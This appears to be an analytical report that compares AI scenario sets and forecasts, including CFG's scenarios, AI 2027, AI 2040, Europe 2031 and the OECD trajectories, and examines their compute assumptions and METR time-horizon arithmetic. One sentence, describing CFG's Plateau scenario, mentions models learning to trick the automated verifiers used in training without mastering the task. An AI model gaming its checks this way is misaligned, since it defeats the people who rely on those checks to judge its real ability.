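So far, the panel has underestimated AI more than it has overestimated it. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on the three easier tiers of the FrontierMath test by 2030, and a little over a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier. This is evidence against the idea that enthusiasm led the institute's experts to overestimate AI. But planners still can't use this question to estimate how likely a stall is.

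### How CFG built its five scenarios

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, published a set of scenarios that includes a real slowdown. CFG says its team started with 25 parameters, chosen because they could change important decisions. It kept nine, including whether AI agents are economically useful, whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, and whether the US has only a narrow lead over China. Each could be true or false, which gives 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten storylines, and revised these with comments from 20 experts. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each. CFG considered assigning probabilities but decided against it.

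Several of the parameters that CFG dropped directly concern the scaling premise, including whether developers get past the "data wall" (the point at which they run out of good training text), whether chips remain scarce, and whether a global recession cuts off funding. CFG called these "upstream" because they matter mainly by making automated AI research more or less likely. Dropping them is a sensible way to shorten the list, but the nine parameters then cover whether AI takes over its own development and leave out why it might fail to.

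CFG ruled out the combination of a US-China arms race and no automated AI research because it assumed that governments would not treat AI as a security priority without rapid gains. But governments can also race because they expect gains that never arrive, and officials cannot use this scenario set to test a defence budget against that possibility.

CFG names two main sources for the growth of training compute. Epoch AI's study of scaling gives an upper limit of 10^29 operations for a single training run by 2030, and the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* gives a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year for the leading company. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were also among the 20 experts. CFG set its own starting rates, from 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau scenario to 3.5-fold in Take-off, and assumed that growth would slow in all five scenarios. Even the fastest starting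 rate is below the four- to fivefold annual growth that CFG reports since 2010.

### What stops progress in Plateau

CFG opens its Plateau scenario by asking what would happen if AI "runs out of steam, long before it runs out of scale". It lists the scenario's assumptions before the story begins. Developers use up the good text on the internet, and synthetic data proves a poor substitute. Reinforcement learning depends on verifiers, programs that check a model's answers automatically, and models learn to trick them without mastering the task. Companies take years to fit AI into complicated work. Investors lose interest amid a trade war and fears of recession.

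In this scenario, progress has levelled off by late 2026, and most companies have stopped training ever-larger models. In early 2027 the leading company makes one last attempt, training a model with five times more compute than any public model has used. In the ending A Bright Winter, the new model is only slightly more reliable than the old ones, AI shares collapse, and by 2029 people regard AI as one more useful tool. In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, the attempt succeeds, progress resumes, and criminals get hold of powerful open models. A Bright Winter is therefore the only one of the ten endings in which an early technical stall lasts to the end of the decade.

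A Bright Winter passes the negation test fairly well. If scaling had stopped in July 2025, the last training run could not have taken place, and the specialised agents that accountants use daily in the story might have been less dependable. Most of the story's 2029 could still exist, because its AI makes basic mistakes and does well mainly at narrow tasks. Unusually, though, the plot requires developers to keep getting more chips and money until 2027, when they discover that adding more no longer helps.

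The scenario also combines several setbacks that could happen separately. A shortage of data would show up first in disappointing models, and a shortage of money in cancelled data centres. In Plateau, both happen at about the same time, so an official can't tell from the story whether either alone would stop progress, or which to watch for.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is open about the premise on its evidence page: "Scaling laws are empirical observations, not natural laws." It adds that progress could level off if compute, data, algorithms, money or system design ran into a limit. The reasoning in Plateau has held up better than the date. The story has AI levelling off in the autumn of 2026, but by then AI was solving mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

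### Is business as usual impossible?

The press release for the set carried the headline *'Business-as-usual' AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*. CFG bases this claim on the spread of existing AI through the economy, arguing that current systems can fundamentally change society "even without further breakthroughs". The argument therefore doesn't depend on continued scaling, although the headline sounds like a claim that AI is bound to keep improving.

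The spread of AI among businesses is uncertain too. On its evidence page, CFG cites official statistics showing that 13.5% of EU businesses used AI in early 2024, up from 8% a year earlier, and a private survey that found 33% had adopted it in 2023. These figures are so far apart that the sources must have measured different things, and neither figure shows how much a business changes after buying the software.

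"Impossible" also looks too strong given CFG's own slow ending, A Bright Winter. In it, change is gradual, most people have time to adapt, and content creators work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it. Many officials would call this business as usual with better software. The scenario report is worded more carefully in places; for example, one heading describes non-disruptive scenarios as "unlikely".

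The press release goes on to call for urgent action, and this call depends more on continued scaling than the headline does. It warns that AI may speed up its own development, that safety methods may fail as capabilities expand, and that technology changes in months while laws take years. If models stopped improving, governments would still have to deal with job losses and misuse, but lawmakers would have time to catch up with the technology.

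### A plateau with a probability of 5%

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* is a web page that the German institute keeps up to date for European decision-makers. It contains three projections for 2026 to 2029, which differ only in how fast AI's capabilities improve. Policy and adoption are treated as consequences of that speed. In the version of 6 August 2026, the institute gave these probabilities:

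| Projection | Probability | AI over the next 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 5% | Improves only marginally on today's best models |
| Continued Pace | 50% | Improves about as fast as in recent years |
| Accelerated Pace | 45% | Improves faster and faster as AI contributes to AI research |

The institute defines this plateau relative to the present, which makes it much lower than the expert panel's slow scenario. The 5% and the 28% therefore measure different things, and comparing them as estimates of "slow progress" would suggest a disagreement that may not exist.

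The institute bases its probabilities on four drivers: new AI system designs, the reliability of agents, the automation of research and software engineering, and humanoid robots. It tracks signals for each one. These include scores on tests of unfamiliar puzzles, software repair and computer use, along with the number of businesses that regularly use agents, the share of code that AI writes at leading companies, and the price of robots. AI tools collect and interpret much of this material, and human experts review it.

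The institute leaves compute out of its drivers because a driver has to be highly uncertain within 36 months. It says openly that it treats the building of data centres as a baseline condition, the same in all three projections. This is partly reasonable, since the institute estimates that a data centre takes two to four years from decision to operation, so companies have already ordered much of the equipment they will use in 2028. But these orders only make the supply of chips likely, not better results from larger models, and investors who change their minds can cancel a half-built site. The institute also lists the growth of computing infrastructure among its signals, as strong evidence against a plateau, so it uses the same item as both a fixed background condition and a reason for the 5%.

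The institute bases the low figure largely on spending. It writes that all four drivers show strong progress, that "no serious AI researcher predicts stagnation", and that investment of more than $600 billion in 2026 ensures further advances. But that investment reflects investors' expectations, which could be wrong, and elsewhere on the page the institute says it is an open question whether the returns on compute are growing or shrinking. It also quotes two prominent researchers who doubt the present approach. Yann LeCun considers transformers, the design behind today's language models, insufficient for general intelligence, and Ilya Sutskever thinks scaling alone will not be enough. Neither predicts stagnation, but if they are right, progress could slow until someone finds a replacement.

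The plateau may still deserve a low probability. Most of the signals the institute tracks had been improving, some very quickly, although none of the new designs it follows had reached commercial use. Models can also gain from better training methods even when compute is scarce. A full stop in progress would have been a poor bet in any of the previous ten years.

However, some of the institute's markers are out of date. It lists scores stagnating below 50% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, as one sign of a plateau, but it also reports a best score of 84.6%. If AI had stopped improving on 6 August 2026, the result would have met the definition of a plateau but lacked this sign of one.

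The institute has also listed eight events that would make it reconsider the probabilities. Five, such as a credible announcement of AGI or the sale of 50,000 humanoid robots, would raise the chance of acceleration. Two would raise the chance of a plateau, namely a major accident and failures that persist across all the leading models. The effect of the last, a geopolitical disruption such as a conflict over chips, would depend on the circumstances. The list leaves out a collapse in AI funding and disappointing results from a very large training run, the two events that end the boom in CFG's Plateau.

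### A stall that the authors call unrealistic

The Canadian set, *AI National Security Scenarios*, states the premise more plainly than any of the others. It grew out of a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the think tank CIGI held with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials and AI researchers. Duncan Cass-Beggs and Matthew da Mota, who wrote the report, name the pace of AI development as perhaps the most fundamental uncertainty and describe five possible paths to 2030:

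- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than today.
- **Plateau:** AI improves somewhat and then slows, perhaps because scaling brings steeply diminishing returns.
- **Fast:** Scaling keeps paying off, along with other innovations.
- **Accelerating:** AI reaches human level at most or all mental tasks.
- **Exponential:** AI far surpasses people.

They combine these with two levels of human control over AI and three possible numbers of leading developers, then choose five of the 30 combinations. One is a stall, one follows the fast path, and three involve superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say they favoured extreme scenarios because these are harder to deal with and governments tend to neglect them. In a footnote, they call the stall "highly unrealistic given recent trends" and describe it as a thought experiment that sets a lower limit and isolates the effects of adoption.

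There is no unstated scaling premise here. The main advice, that governments should prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, also passes the negation test. The stated reason is that even a 5% chance would justify preparing, so the advice requires only that continued progress be possible.

The selection leaves a gap in the middle. Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat the plateau and fast paths as interchangeable, because people living through a plateau could not rule out that a breakthrough was about to end it. That reasoning holds for an intelligence agency watching for sudden danger, but a finance ministry would see a large difference between two more years of rapid gains and four.

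The stall scenario also assumes more progress than its name suggests. Capabilities hardly change, but AI becomes much more reliable and easier to control, because the authors chose only the controllable version, as the scenario's title indicates. Many plans for AI agents depend on improved reliability, so a ministry that intends to let agents process benefit claims could find that its plan works in this scenario. To see the plan fail, the ministry would need a stall in which AI keeps making the mistakes it makes now.

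### The four sets compared

| Set | Capability floor | Date of slowdown | Causes given | Level of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | By the end of 2030, AI does half of eight-hour freelance software jobs and robots do simple chores. A halt would count as "slow" but has no option of its own. | None | None | Annex. The original summary described the floor as close to current levels. |
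| CFG | By 2029, AI is useful for narrow tasks and still makes basic errors. | Late 2026, with a failed training run in 2027 | Lack of data, verifiers that models can trick, loss of funding | Varied, with assumptions listed in the main text |
| appliedAI Institute | By 2029, AI is marginally better than in August 2026. | From the start | Diminishing returns or unforeseen bottlenecks | Speed of progress varied. Growth in compute is an assumption in the main text. |
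| CIGI | By 2030, AI is slightly more capable than in 2026 but much more reliable. | Soon after 2026, by implication | Unspecified technical obstacles, or a global catastrophe | Varied |

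## Single-path scenarios from AI safety writers and the figures others borrow from them

A scenario set can vary AI progress by giving each scenario its own speed, but the writer of a single-path scenario must pick one course for compute, investment and ability. The best-known writers explain their choice, sometimes in great detail, but often in a separate supplement. Other authors then borrow the story or its figures and leave out some of the conditions.

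### Counting orders of magnitude

*Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, puts the premise of continued scaling at the centre of its main text. He counts progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or tenfold increases. The physical compute behind leading models had been growing by about half an OOM a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had contributed about as much again. He expected the two together to add three to six OOMs between GPT-4 and the end of 2027.

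He also included "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason. He concluded that AI would make another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a bright high-school pupil. That would make AGI plausible by 2027.

Aschenbrenner argues for the claims about inputs and money. He estimates the cost and power demand of future computing clusters, up to one costing a trillion dollars around 2030, and says the shortage of training text widens the uncertainty. He also says the trend must end because spending cannot keep multiplying far into the 2030s.

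Aschenbrenner mostly assumes that a given number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) will bring the same size of jump in ability as before. His main evidence is one earlier jump and a comparison of models with schoolchildren. Unhobbling has no unit, so it can't be added to compute and algorithmic efficiency. Still, much of the progress since 2024 has come from reasoning models, which fit his description of unhobbling.

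"Situational Awareness" states its premise of continued scaling in the main text, where readers can easily challenge it, but the premise can get lost when people retell the forecast. Aschenbrenner wrote that the forecast required only a belief in straight lines on a graph, and people can repeat that remark without mentioning the power stations that scaling would require or the shortage of training text.

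### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent around the end of 2027. The story has two endings, and both depend on growth in compute that mostly happens before the story splits.

The main text of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* presents compute growth as an event in the story. OpenBrain trains a model with 10^27 operations and builds data centres that could train one with 10^28. A note refers to a supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which explains the numbers. It projects that chips would improve 1.35-fold a year and factories would make 1.65 times as many each year, so the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.25-fold a year. The leading company would also increase its share of that stock 1.5-fold a year, from about 5% to 20%, so its own compute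 would grow 3.4-fold a year.

| Projection | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, in Nvidia H100 equivalents | 8.5 million | 18 million | 40 million | 100 million |
| Power for the world's AI data centres | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |
| World spending on AI data centres | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |
| Leading company's revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
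| Leading company's compute bill | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

Dean calls the sections on chip production and chip ownership "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario", but warns that those on how the leading company uses its chips, on automated research, and on revenue and training runs are "far more conditional" on the story's rapid progress. The first three rows of the table are therefore more or less independent of the story, while the last two depend on OpenBrain's AI becoming as useful as the story says.

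This warning is in the summary at the top. A reader who goes straight to the revenue section finds it labelled "an informed forecast based on public information", as is the section on chip production. Even the independent sections depend slightly on the story. The 2027 chip figure includes a small gain from AI-assisted chip design, and the leading company builds its own data centres partly because it expects $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026.

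In the forecast, training compute grows 20-fold between the first model and the one OpenBrain finishes in March 2027. Dean expects no large pre-training runs after that. OpenBrain keeps improving the model it has, mostly through reinforcement learning and similar methods, which take 95% of its training compute by the end of the year. Little in the story would have to change if larger pre-training runs stopped improving models in 2027. But if the chip supply had stopped growing in April 2025, OpenBrain could not have trained the models that automate its research, unless much better methods had made up for the missing compute.

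### How the forecast can become circular

In the scenario, OpenBrain's revenue from selling AI pays for the chips it needs to make that AI good enough to sell. Inference Magazine's *AI 2027*, a review of the scenario, objects that the research budget depends on revenue, which depends on businesses replacing workers with AI very quickly, and that a more cautious estimate at any point lowers all the others. At the time of the review, OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in revenue only in 2029, two years after OpenBrain passes that figure. The projection of $100 billion by mid-2027 came from an outside group, whose analysis the reviewer considered flimsy.

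Such a loop is acceptable in a story, since real companies do reinvest what they earn, but neither half is evidence for the other. A planner might cite the $100 billion compute bill as evidence that AI will advance quickly, although Dean reached that figure by assuming rapid progress. The first three rows of the table are safer to cite for this purpose.

The objection about revenue has not held up well so far, because AI companies' revenue has grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted. The reviewer's other objection is about how much research speeds up once AI can write all the code. *AI 2027* estimates that such AI would make research five times faster, while Inference Magazine estimates a gain between 20% and threefold, because researchers are already short of compute for experiments. OpenBrain would have only about 25 chips for experiments per automated programmer. If the reviewer is right,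 compute remains the limit even after AI starts doing research work, and the scenario depends on growing chip supplies for longer than it seems to.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The date in the title of AI 2027 came from a separate timelines model, which estimated when AI would match a leading company's best engineer at any coding task. The story places this in March 2027. One of the model's two methods extended METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete.

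The authors gave substantial weight to a "superexponential" version of the trend, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for all the doublings that could ever follow is

$$D + 0.9D + 0.9^2D + \dots = \frac{D}{1 - 0.9} = 10D$$

With a first doubling of five months, AI could complete tasks of any length whatever after 50 months.

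In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of this model. titotal showed that enormous changes to the starting task length barely move the forecast date. That length does not appear in the sum above, so on this curve the forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's earlier measurements badly and that the forecast included little argument for the curve's shape.

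Their reason was that long tasks are largely chains of short ones, so an AI that learns to work reliably for an hour also gains part of the ability to work for three hours. Inference Magazine doubted this too, having heard that reinforcement learning was not carrying over well to longer tasks. The magazine reported that on this curve AI would go from four-hour tasks to tasks of two years and seven months during 2026. METR's estimate in May 2026, at an 80% success rate, was just over three hours.

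A second method, based on a test of AI research skills, had a weakness that bears more directly on scaling. It relied on scores following an S-shaped curve, which earlier work had fitted to older models and multiple-choice tests. The reviewer pointed out that the older models had improved through larger pre-training runs and the newer ones through reinforcement learning, so the curve might not apply to the newer models.

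Both methods extend a trend across calendar dates, so they take for granted that whatever drove the trend will keep growing. That includes compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) directly links growth in compute to growth in task length.

Eli Lifland, a co-author, accepted several of titotal's points and corrected the published description, but continued to defend some superexponential growth. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that includes compute and research labour as explicit inputs. With the new model, the project forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than before, mainly because it expected AI to speed up research less before that point. By the summer of 2026, the project had written its next scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments do nothing.

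### AI 2040: slower software, more chips

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation, not a forecast. The story begins much as *AI 2027* does, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote parts of both scenarios. The American government then makes only good decisions. It agrees with China to put nearly all AI chips in data centres that both countries can inspect, and the two delay superintelligence until 2040.

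A reader might expect a slowdown to include compute, but it does the opposite. The two governments hold back new algorithms, which are hard to monitor and easy to copy, and let AI improve mainly through larger amounts of compute. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by someone who had commented on a draft, quotes the growth rates from one of the supplements:

| Period | Growth in OOMs a year | Growth as a multiple |
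|---|---|---|
| 2030 to 2033 | About 0.7 | Fivefold a year |
| 2034 to 2040 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.3-fold to twofold a year |

By 2033 the world would have about 100 times the compute of 2030, and by 2040 about 10,000 times.

The critique compares this compute to dry tinder. By the project's own estimate, ten times more compute would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, that period would pass 25 times faster than in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the period would pass about 600 times faster than in 2030, so a year's progress might take less than a day. A commenter replied that this was too simple because more chips would not shorten some steps, such as waiting a week for an experiment's result. The critique leans towards the reverse policy, in which governments would freeze construction of chip factories and data centres and let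 software improve slowly.

Plan A depends on the scaling premise twice. It calls for an agreement around 2030 because it assumes that progress would continue until then without one. After the agreement, it needs a stronger version of the premise, because most of the improvement has to come from adding compute while governments hold back new methods. If the methods of 2030 had reached their limit, the AI "geniuses" that solve the world's problems in the mid-2030s would not appear, and governments would have to choose between waiting and allowing the algorithms they had held back as too dangerous.

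One commenter on the critique doubts the first of these assumptions, because present language models seem to them to learn new skills too slowly to set off runaway progress. The commenter still worries that these models attract the money to pay for an enormous stock of compute, which some later kind of AI could use. The claims about money and compute would then hold even though the claim about abilities failed.

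Astral Codex Ten concedes that if AI is on course for only a few clever inventions in the 2040s, its author is wrong about everything and the plan hardly matters. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* spreads its reasoning over more than a dozen supplements. The main text gives the dates, but the explanation for 2040 is in a collapsed section that links to a further supplement on how capabilities scale. A reader who otherwise admired the detail commented that the political assumptions were not explicit either, and suggested listing what the paper relies on.

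### Europe 2031 and an inherited figure

A scenario can inherit premises through figures or storylines that its authors take from an earlier scenario. *AI 2040* takes a storyline from earlier work by the same authors. *Europe 2031*, which a separate group of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors published in June 2026, is the more instructive case. In it, Europe falls behind in AI, the United States starts rationing access to the best models in 2029, and by 2031 Europe must choose between American protection, dependence on China and isolation. *Europe 2031*'s *About* (2026) calls *AI 2027* a major inspiration.

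The *Compute Forecast* (2026), a supplement to Europe 2031, says its projections "draw heavily" on the forecast behind *AI 2027* and links to it. The table shows how the figures carry over from one text to the other.

| | *AI 2027* compute forecast | Europe 2031 compute forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Last year covered | 2027 in the text | 2031 |
| Power for the world's AI data centres | 62 GW in 2027 | 435 GW in 2030, from a linked spreadsheet, replaced by about 370 GW in 2031 |
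| Expected slowdown | After 2027, growth in chip production falls from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year | Growth in total compute falls from about 2.2-fold a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031 |
| Dependence on the story | Low for world totals, high for use, revenue and training runs | None |
| Who pays | AI developers with revenue in the tens of billions of dollars | Rapidly increasing demand |

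The 435 gigawatts that Europe 2031 started from do not appear in Dean's text and are hard to derive from it. His table shows 33 gigawatts being added during 2027. If yearly additions then grew 1.25-fold a year, in line with the slowdown he expected in chip production, the total in 2030 would be about 220 gigawatts, roughly half of 435. The spreadsheet may rest on other assumptions, but a reader of the two forecasts alone cannot tell what they are.

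Europe 2031 lowered the figure because the machines that print the most advanced chips are scarce, and checked the result against the number of those machines likely to exist in 2031. The same rough calculation from Dean's table gives about 300 gigawatts for that year, so the new estimate is much closer to his text than the one it replaced. The new estimate may not be too high, because Europe 2031 puts the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026, which is twice what Dean had projected if both count the same things.

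Europe 2031 is less accurate about the earlier forecast's conditions. It says the forecast "does not presuppose" its authors' other predictions about AI progress. That is nearly true of the world totals, which Europe 2031 borrowed, but Dean had called them only relatively independent of those predictions, and had said that more than half of the document did depend on them. The check against chip-making machines also tests only whether the industry could build that much compute, not whether anyone would pay for it. Epoch AI's study of scaling to 2030 had the same gap.

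*Europe 2031* sets a target that depends on the world total it inherited. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI compute, and in the story's hopeful alternative it aims for 15% by 2031. Frederike, in *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, calculates that this would take 55 gigawatts on European soil, compared with about 2 today. Running all year, those data centres would use about 480 terawatt-hours of electricity, more than Germany consumed in 2024. If the world built half as much compute as the forecast expects, the same 15% would require about 28 gigawatts. A government that commits to a fixed number of gigawatts instead of a share is therefore relying on the forecast being right.

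Frederike says that the story "buries most of its assumptions". That is a little harsh on the compute assumptions, since the story links to a supplement with sources and a spreadsheet. The criticism is fair for the short version of Europe 2031, which recommends "tens of gigawatts" of compute without mentioning the forecast or its source. The premise is disclosed at the annex level.

The story would fail the negation test. Frederike notes that other developers had been matching the leading models within three to four months on average. If AI had stopped improving in June 2026, European firms could therefore have bought similar AI from several suppliers by 2027, and American rationing in 2029 would have harmed them much less. In the story, the United States and China ban the most advanced open models in 2027, so European firms cannot fall back on those. But the story still works only if the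 leaders keep pulling ahead, which Frederike describes as a bet that the observed trend will break.

Borrowing also makes forecasts look more independent than they are. The Centre for Future Generations also used this supplement's 3.4-fold growth rate, and Dean in turn extended Epoch AI's trend for chip efficiency. An official who finds rapid growth in compute in *AI 2027*, the Centre's set and Europe 2031 might count them as three independent forecasts. But much of their agreement comes from one chain of estimates, and a mistake early in the chain would affect all three.

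### What a summary leaves out

Even careful retellings of *AI 2027* leave out its compute premise. The three-paragraph plot summary in Inference Magazine begins with developers extending "our existing AI research techniques" until AI can do AI research, after which hundreds of thousands of copies speed up progress. The summary covers the arms race, the whistleblower and both endings, but not the larger training runs or the tenfold growth in the world's AI compute, so a reader would conclude that better methods alone drove the progress. The omission is more telling because the rest of the review discusses compute at length, so the reviewer plainly knew that it mattered.

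Some critics also miss the supplement, a compute forecast. In a comment thread begun by mchusma, one reader complained that *AI 2027* ignored the physical limits on making chips. Another replied with a link to the forecast, which has separate sections on wafers, packaging and memory. The complaint was wrong about the project as a whole but understandable from someone who had read only the story.

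### The authors' case for one detailed path

The AI Futures Project would reply that a summary defeats the purpose. When it launched *AI 2040*, the group wrote that it wanted to work things out "step by step" and avoid abstractions such as doom or utopia. It uses a related method, "scenario scrutiny", to expose the gaps in a policy by writing out what would happen if a government adopted it. Astral Codex Ten reports that *AI 2040* is also meant to set a minimum standard, so that anyone who proposes a different AI policy should be able to say where it leads in as much detail.

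The record supports part of this defence. titotal could find the flaw in the superexponential curve because the authors had published their model, and they later built a better one. A supplement gave the growth in compute for each period, so the critic of Plan A could calculate how fast the danger would grow. The old power estimate was also visible, so Europe 2031 could reduce it. Few government scenario sets give outsiders as much to check.

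All of these critics had opened the supplements, however. A detailed story draws attention to its events, and people argue about whether a president would sign the treaty or a spy could steal the model. The growth in chips that makes those events possible is in the background of nearly every chapter, and readers who doubt that growth have to know to look for a spreadsheet.

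## What changes when the premise is stated and varied

The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) states in its abstract that AI might stop improving. It describes four scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI progresses, and it attaches numbers to each. Readers can therefore check the premise of continued scaling against later measurements, and officials can work out how much a policy depends on it.

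### Four speeds of progress

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Causes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | About as capable as in 2025. It does tasks that take people hours, but needs detailed instructions and checking. | Larger models or more reasoning training stop bringing gains, compute or data run short, or investment falls sharply. | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
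| Progress Slows | A useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Developers have already made the easy improvements, returns shrink, and investors hold back. | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Does many professional tasks that take people about a month, if they can be done on a computer | Scaling keeps working until 2030, or new methods bring similar gains. | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on a chip |
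| Progress Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks | Scaling, breakthroughs and AI's own help with AI research combine. | The cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster and faster |

The evidence chapter describes scaling laws as trends in past data that might not continue. Hobbs and colleagues also give reasons for and against believing each scenario. In favour of a stall, they cite signs that larger models were already bringing smaller gains than developers had expected. Against it, they argue that five years without any useful new method would be unusual, and that scaling would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing.

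They conclude that the evidence cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, and they decline to give probabilities. The nine specialists they interviewed mostly expected AI in 2030 to fall between Progress Slows and Progress Continues, though some considered a halt plausible and some considered superintelligence plausible. Evidence can be too weak to exclude an unlikely outcome, so this does not mean the four scenarios are equally likely.

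By the negation test, Progress Stalls needs none of the six claims about scaling. Its capability floor is roughly the AI of 2025, whereas even the slow scenarios in GO-Science's 2026 set need rapid progress until 2028. The list of causes for the stall is less useful, because Hobbs and colleagues join them with "or". Like CFG in its Plateau scenario, they do not show what a loss of funding or a technical limit would look like on its own, though they mention that a technical stall could coincide with high investment.

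### How METR measures a time horizon

The OECD paper quantifies each speed using METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what ordinary test scores meant in practice.

METR pays experienced professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. This average is the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the length of the task. It can be written as

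$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here p(t) is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is h, because p(h) is one half. The constant k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, h was 137 minutes and the 80% time horizon was 26 minutes. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.83, which would give GPT-5 a 26% chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

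The measure describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the AI's chance of success on each one. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

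The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed were new to the problem, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. An AI system with an eight-hour time horizon therefore may not be able to do a day of the work done by an employee who knows the business and has to deal with colleagues.

### The OECD's arithmetic

Between 2019 and 2025, the 50% time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. The Progress Continues scenario keeps this rate. In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and in Progress Accelerates, each takes 10% less time. In Progress Stalls, the horizon doubles once more and then stops growing.

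If the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, the total time for n doublings is

$$T_n = D(1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1}) = D\,\frac{r^n - 1}{r - 1}$$

When r is 1, the total is simply nD. To find how many doublings fit into a given time T, the formula can be rearranged:

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(1 + (r-1)\,T/D\right)}{\ln r}$$

The evidence in the OECD paper runs to October 2025, and 56 months after that is June 2030. With D at seven months, T/D is exactly 8. For the slow scenario, n is ln 3.4 / ln 1.3, or 4.7 doublings. For the accelerating one, it is ln 0.2 / ln 0.9, or 15.3. Multiplying the starting value of 137 minutes by 2ⁿ gives these results:

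| Scenario | Doublings by June 2030 | Calculated time horizon | Figure in the OECD paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | 1 | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | 4.7 | 58 hours | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | 8 | 585 hours | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | 15.3 | About 90,000 hours | More than 1 month |

The paper's table gives GPT-5's starting value as 137 minutes, but its text gives 217. METR reports GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so 217 is probably a miscopy of 2:17. The results confirm that the calculations used 137 minutes, since starting from 217 would put the ceiling in the stall scenario above seven hours and the end of Progress Continues above one month.

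A less obvious problem is that "24 days" assumes 24 hours of work per day. The calculated 585 hours would fill about 73 eight-hour days, or three and a half months of full-time work. An official who reads "24 days" will probably think of a project lasting about five working weeks, so the scenario is roughly three times as ambitious as it looks. Likewise, "2 days" is more than seven working days.

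The description of the slow scenario also allows a slightly slower reading, in which the first doubling already takes 30% longer, or 9.1 months. The result is then 36 hours, which also rounds to two days. The slow scenario's time horizon for mid-2030 is therefore between 36 and 58 hours of work.

The accelerating curve is the same kind that *AI 2027* used. With a first doubling of seven months, it reaches infinity after 70 months, in August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues do not extend any result beyond one month, because they think the measure stops being useful there. They also call the 10% figure "relatively arbitrary" and show how the dates change with it. AI would reach the level of Progress Accelerates in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if each were 3% faster, and in 2037 with no acceleration.

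### Comparing the scenarios with later measurements

AI passed the 4.6-hour ceiling of the stall scenario before the OECD paper came out. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had added to its results in December 2025. By February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for that estimate, which is wide but entirely above the ceiling.

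METR warned in May 2026 that its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. It then added longer ones, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

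The new estimate of a working week, or about 40 hours, is already within the range of 36 to 58 hours that the slow scenario gives for mid-2030. It is also more than four times what either faster path gives for the release of GPT-6 Astra, 13 months after GPT-5. In that time, a steady seven-month doubling would have raised the time horizon from 137 minutes to 8.3 hours, and the accelerating curve would have raised it to 8.8 hours.

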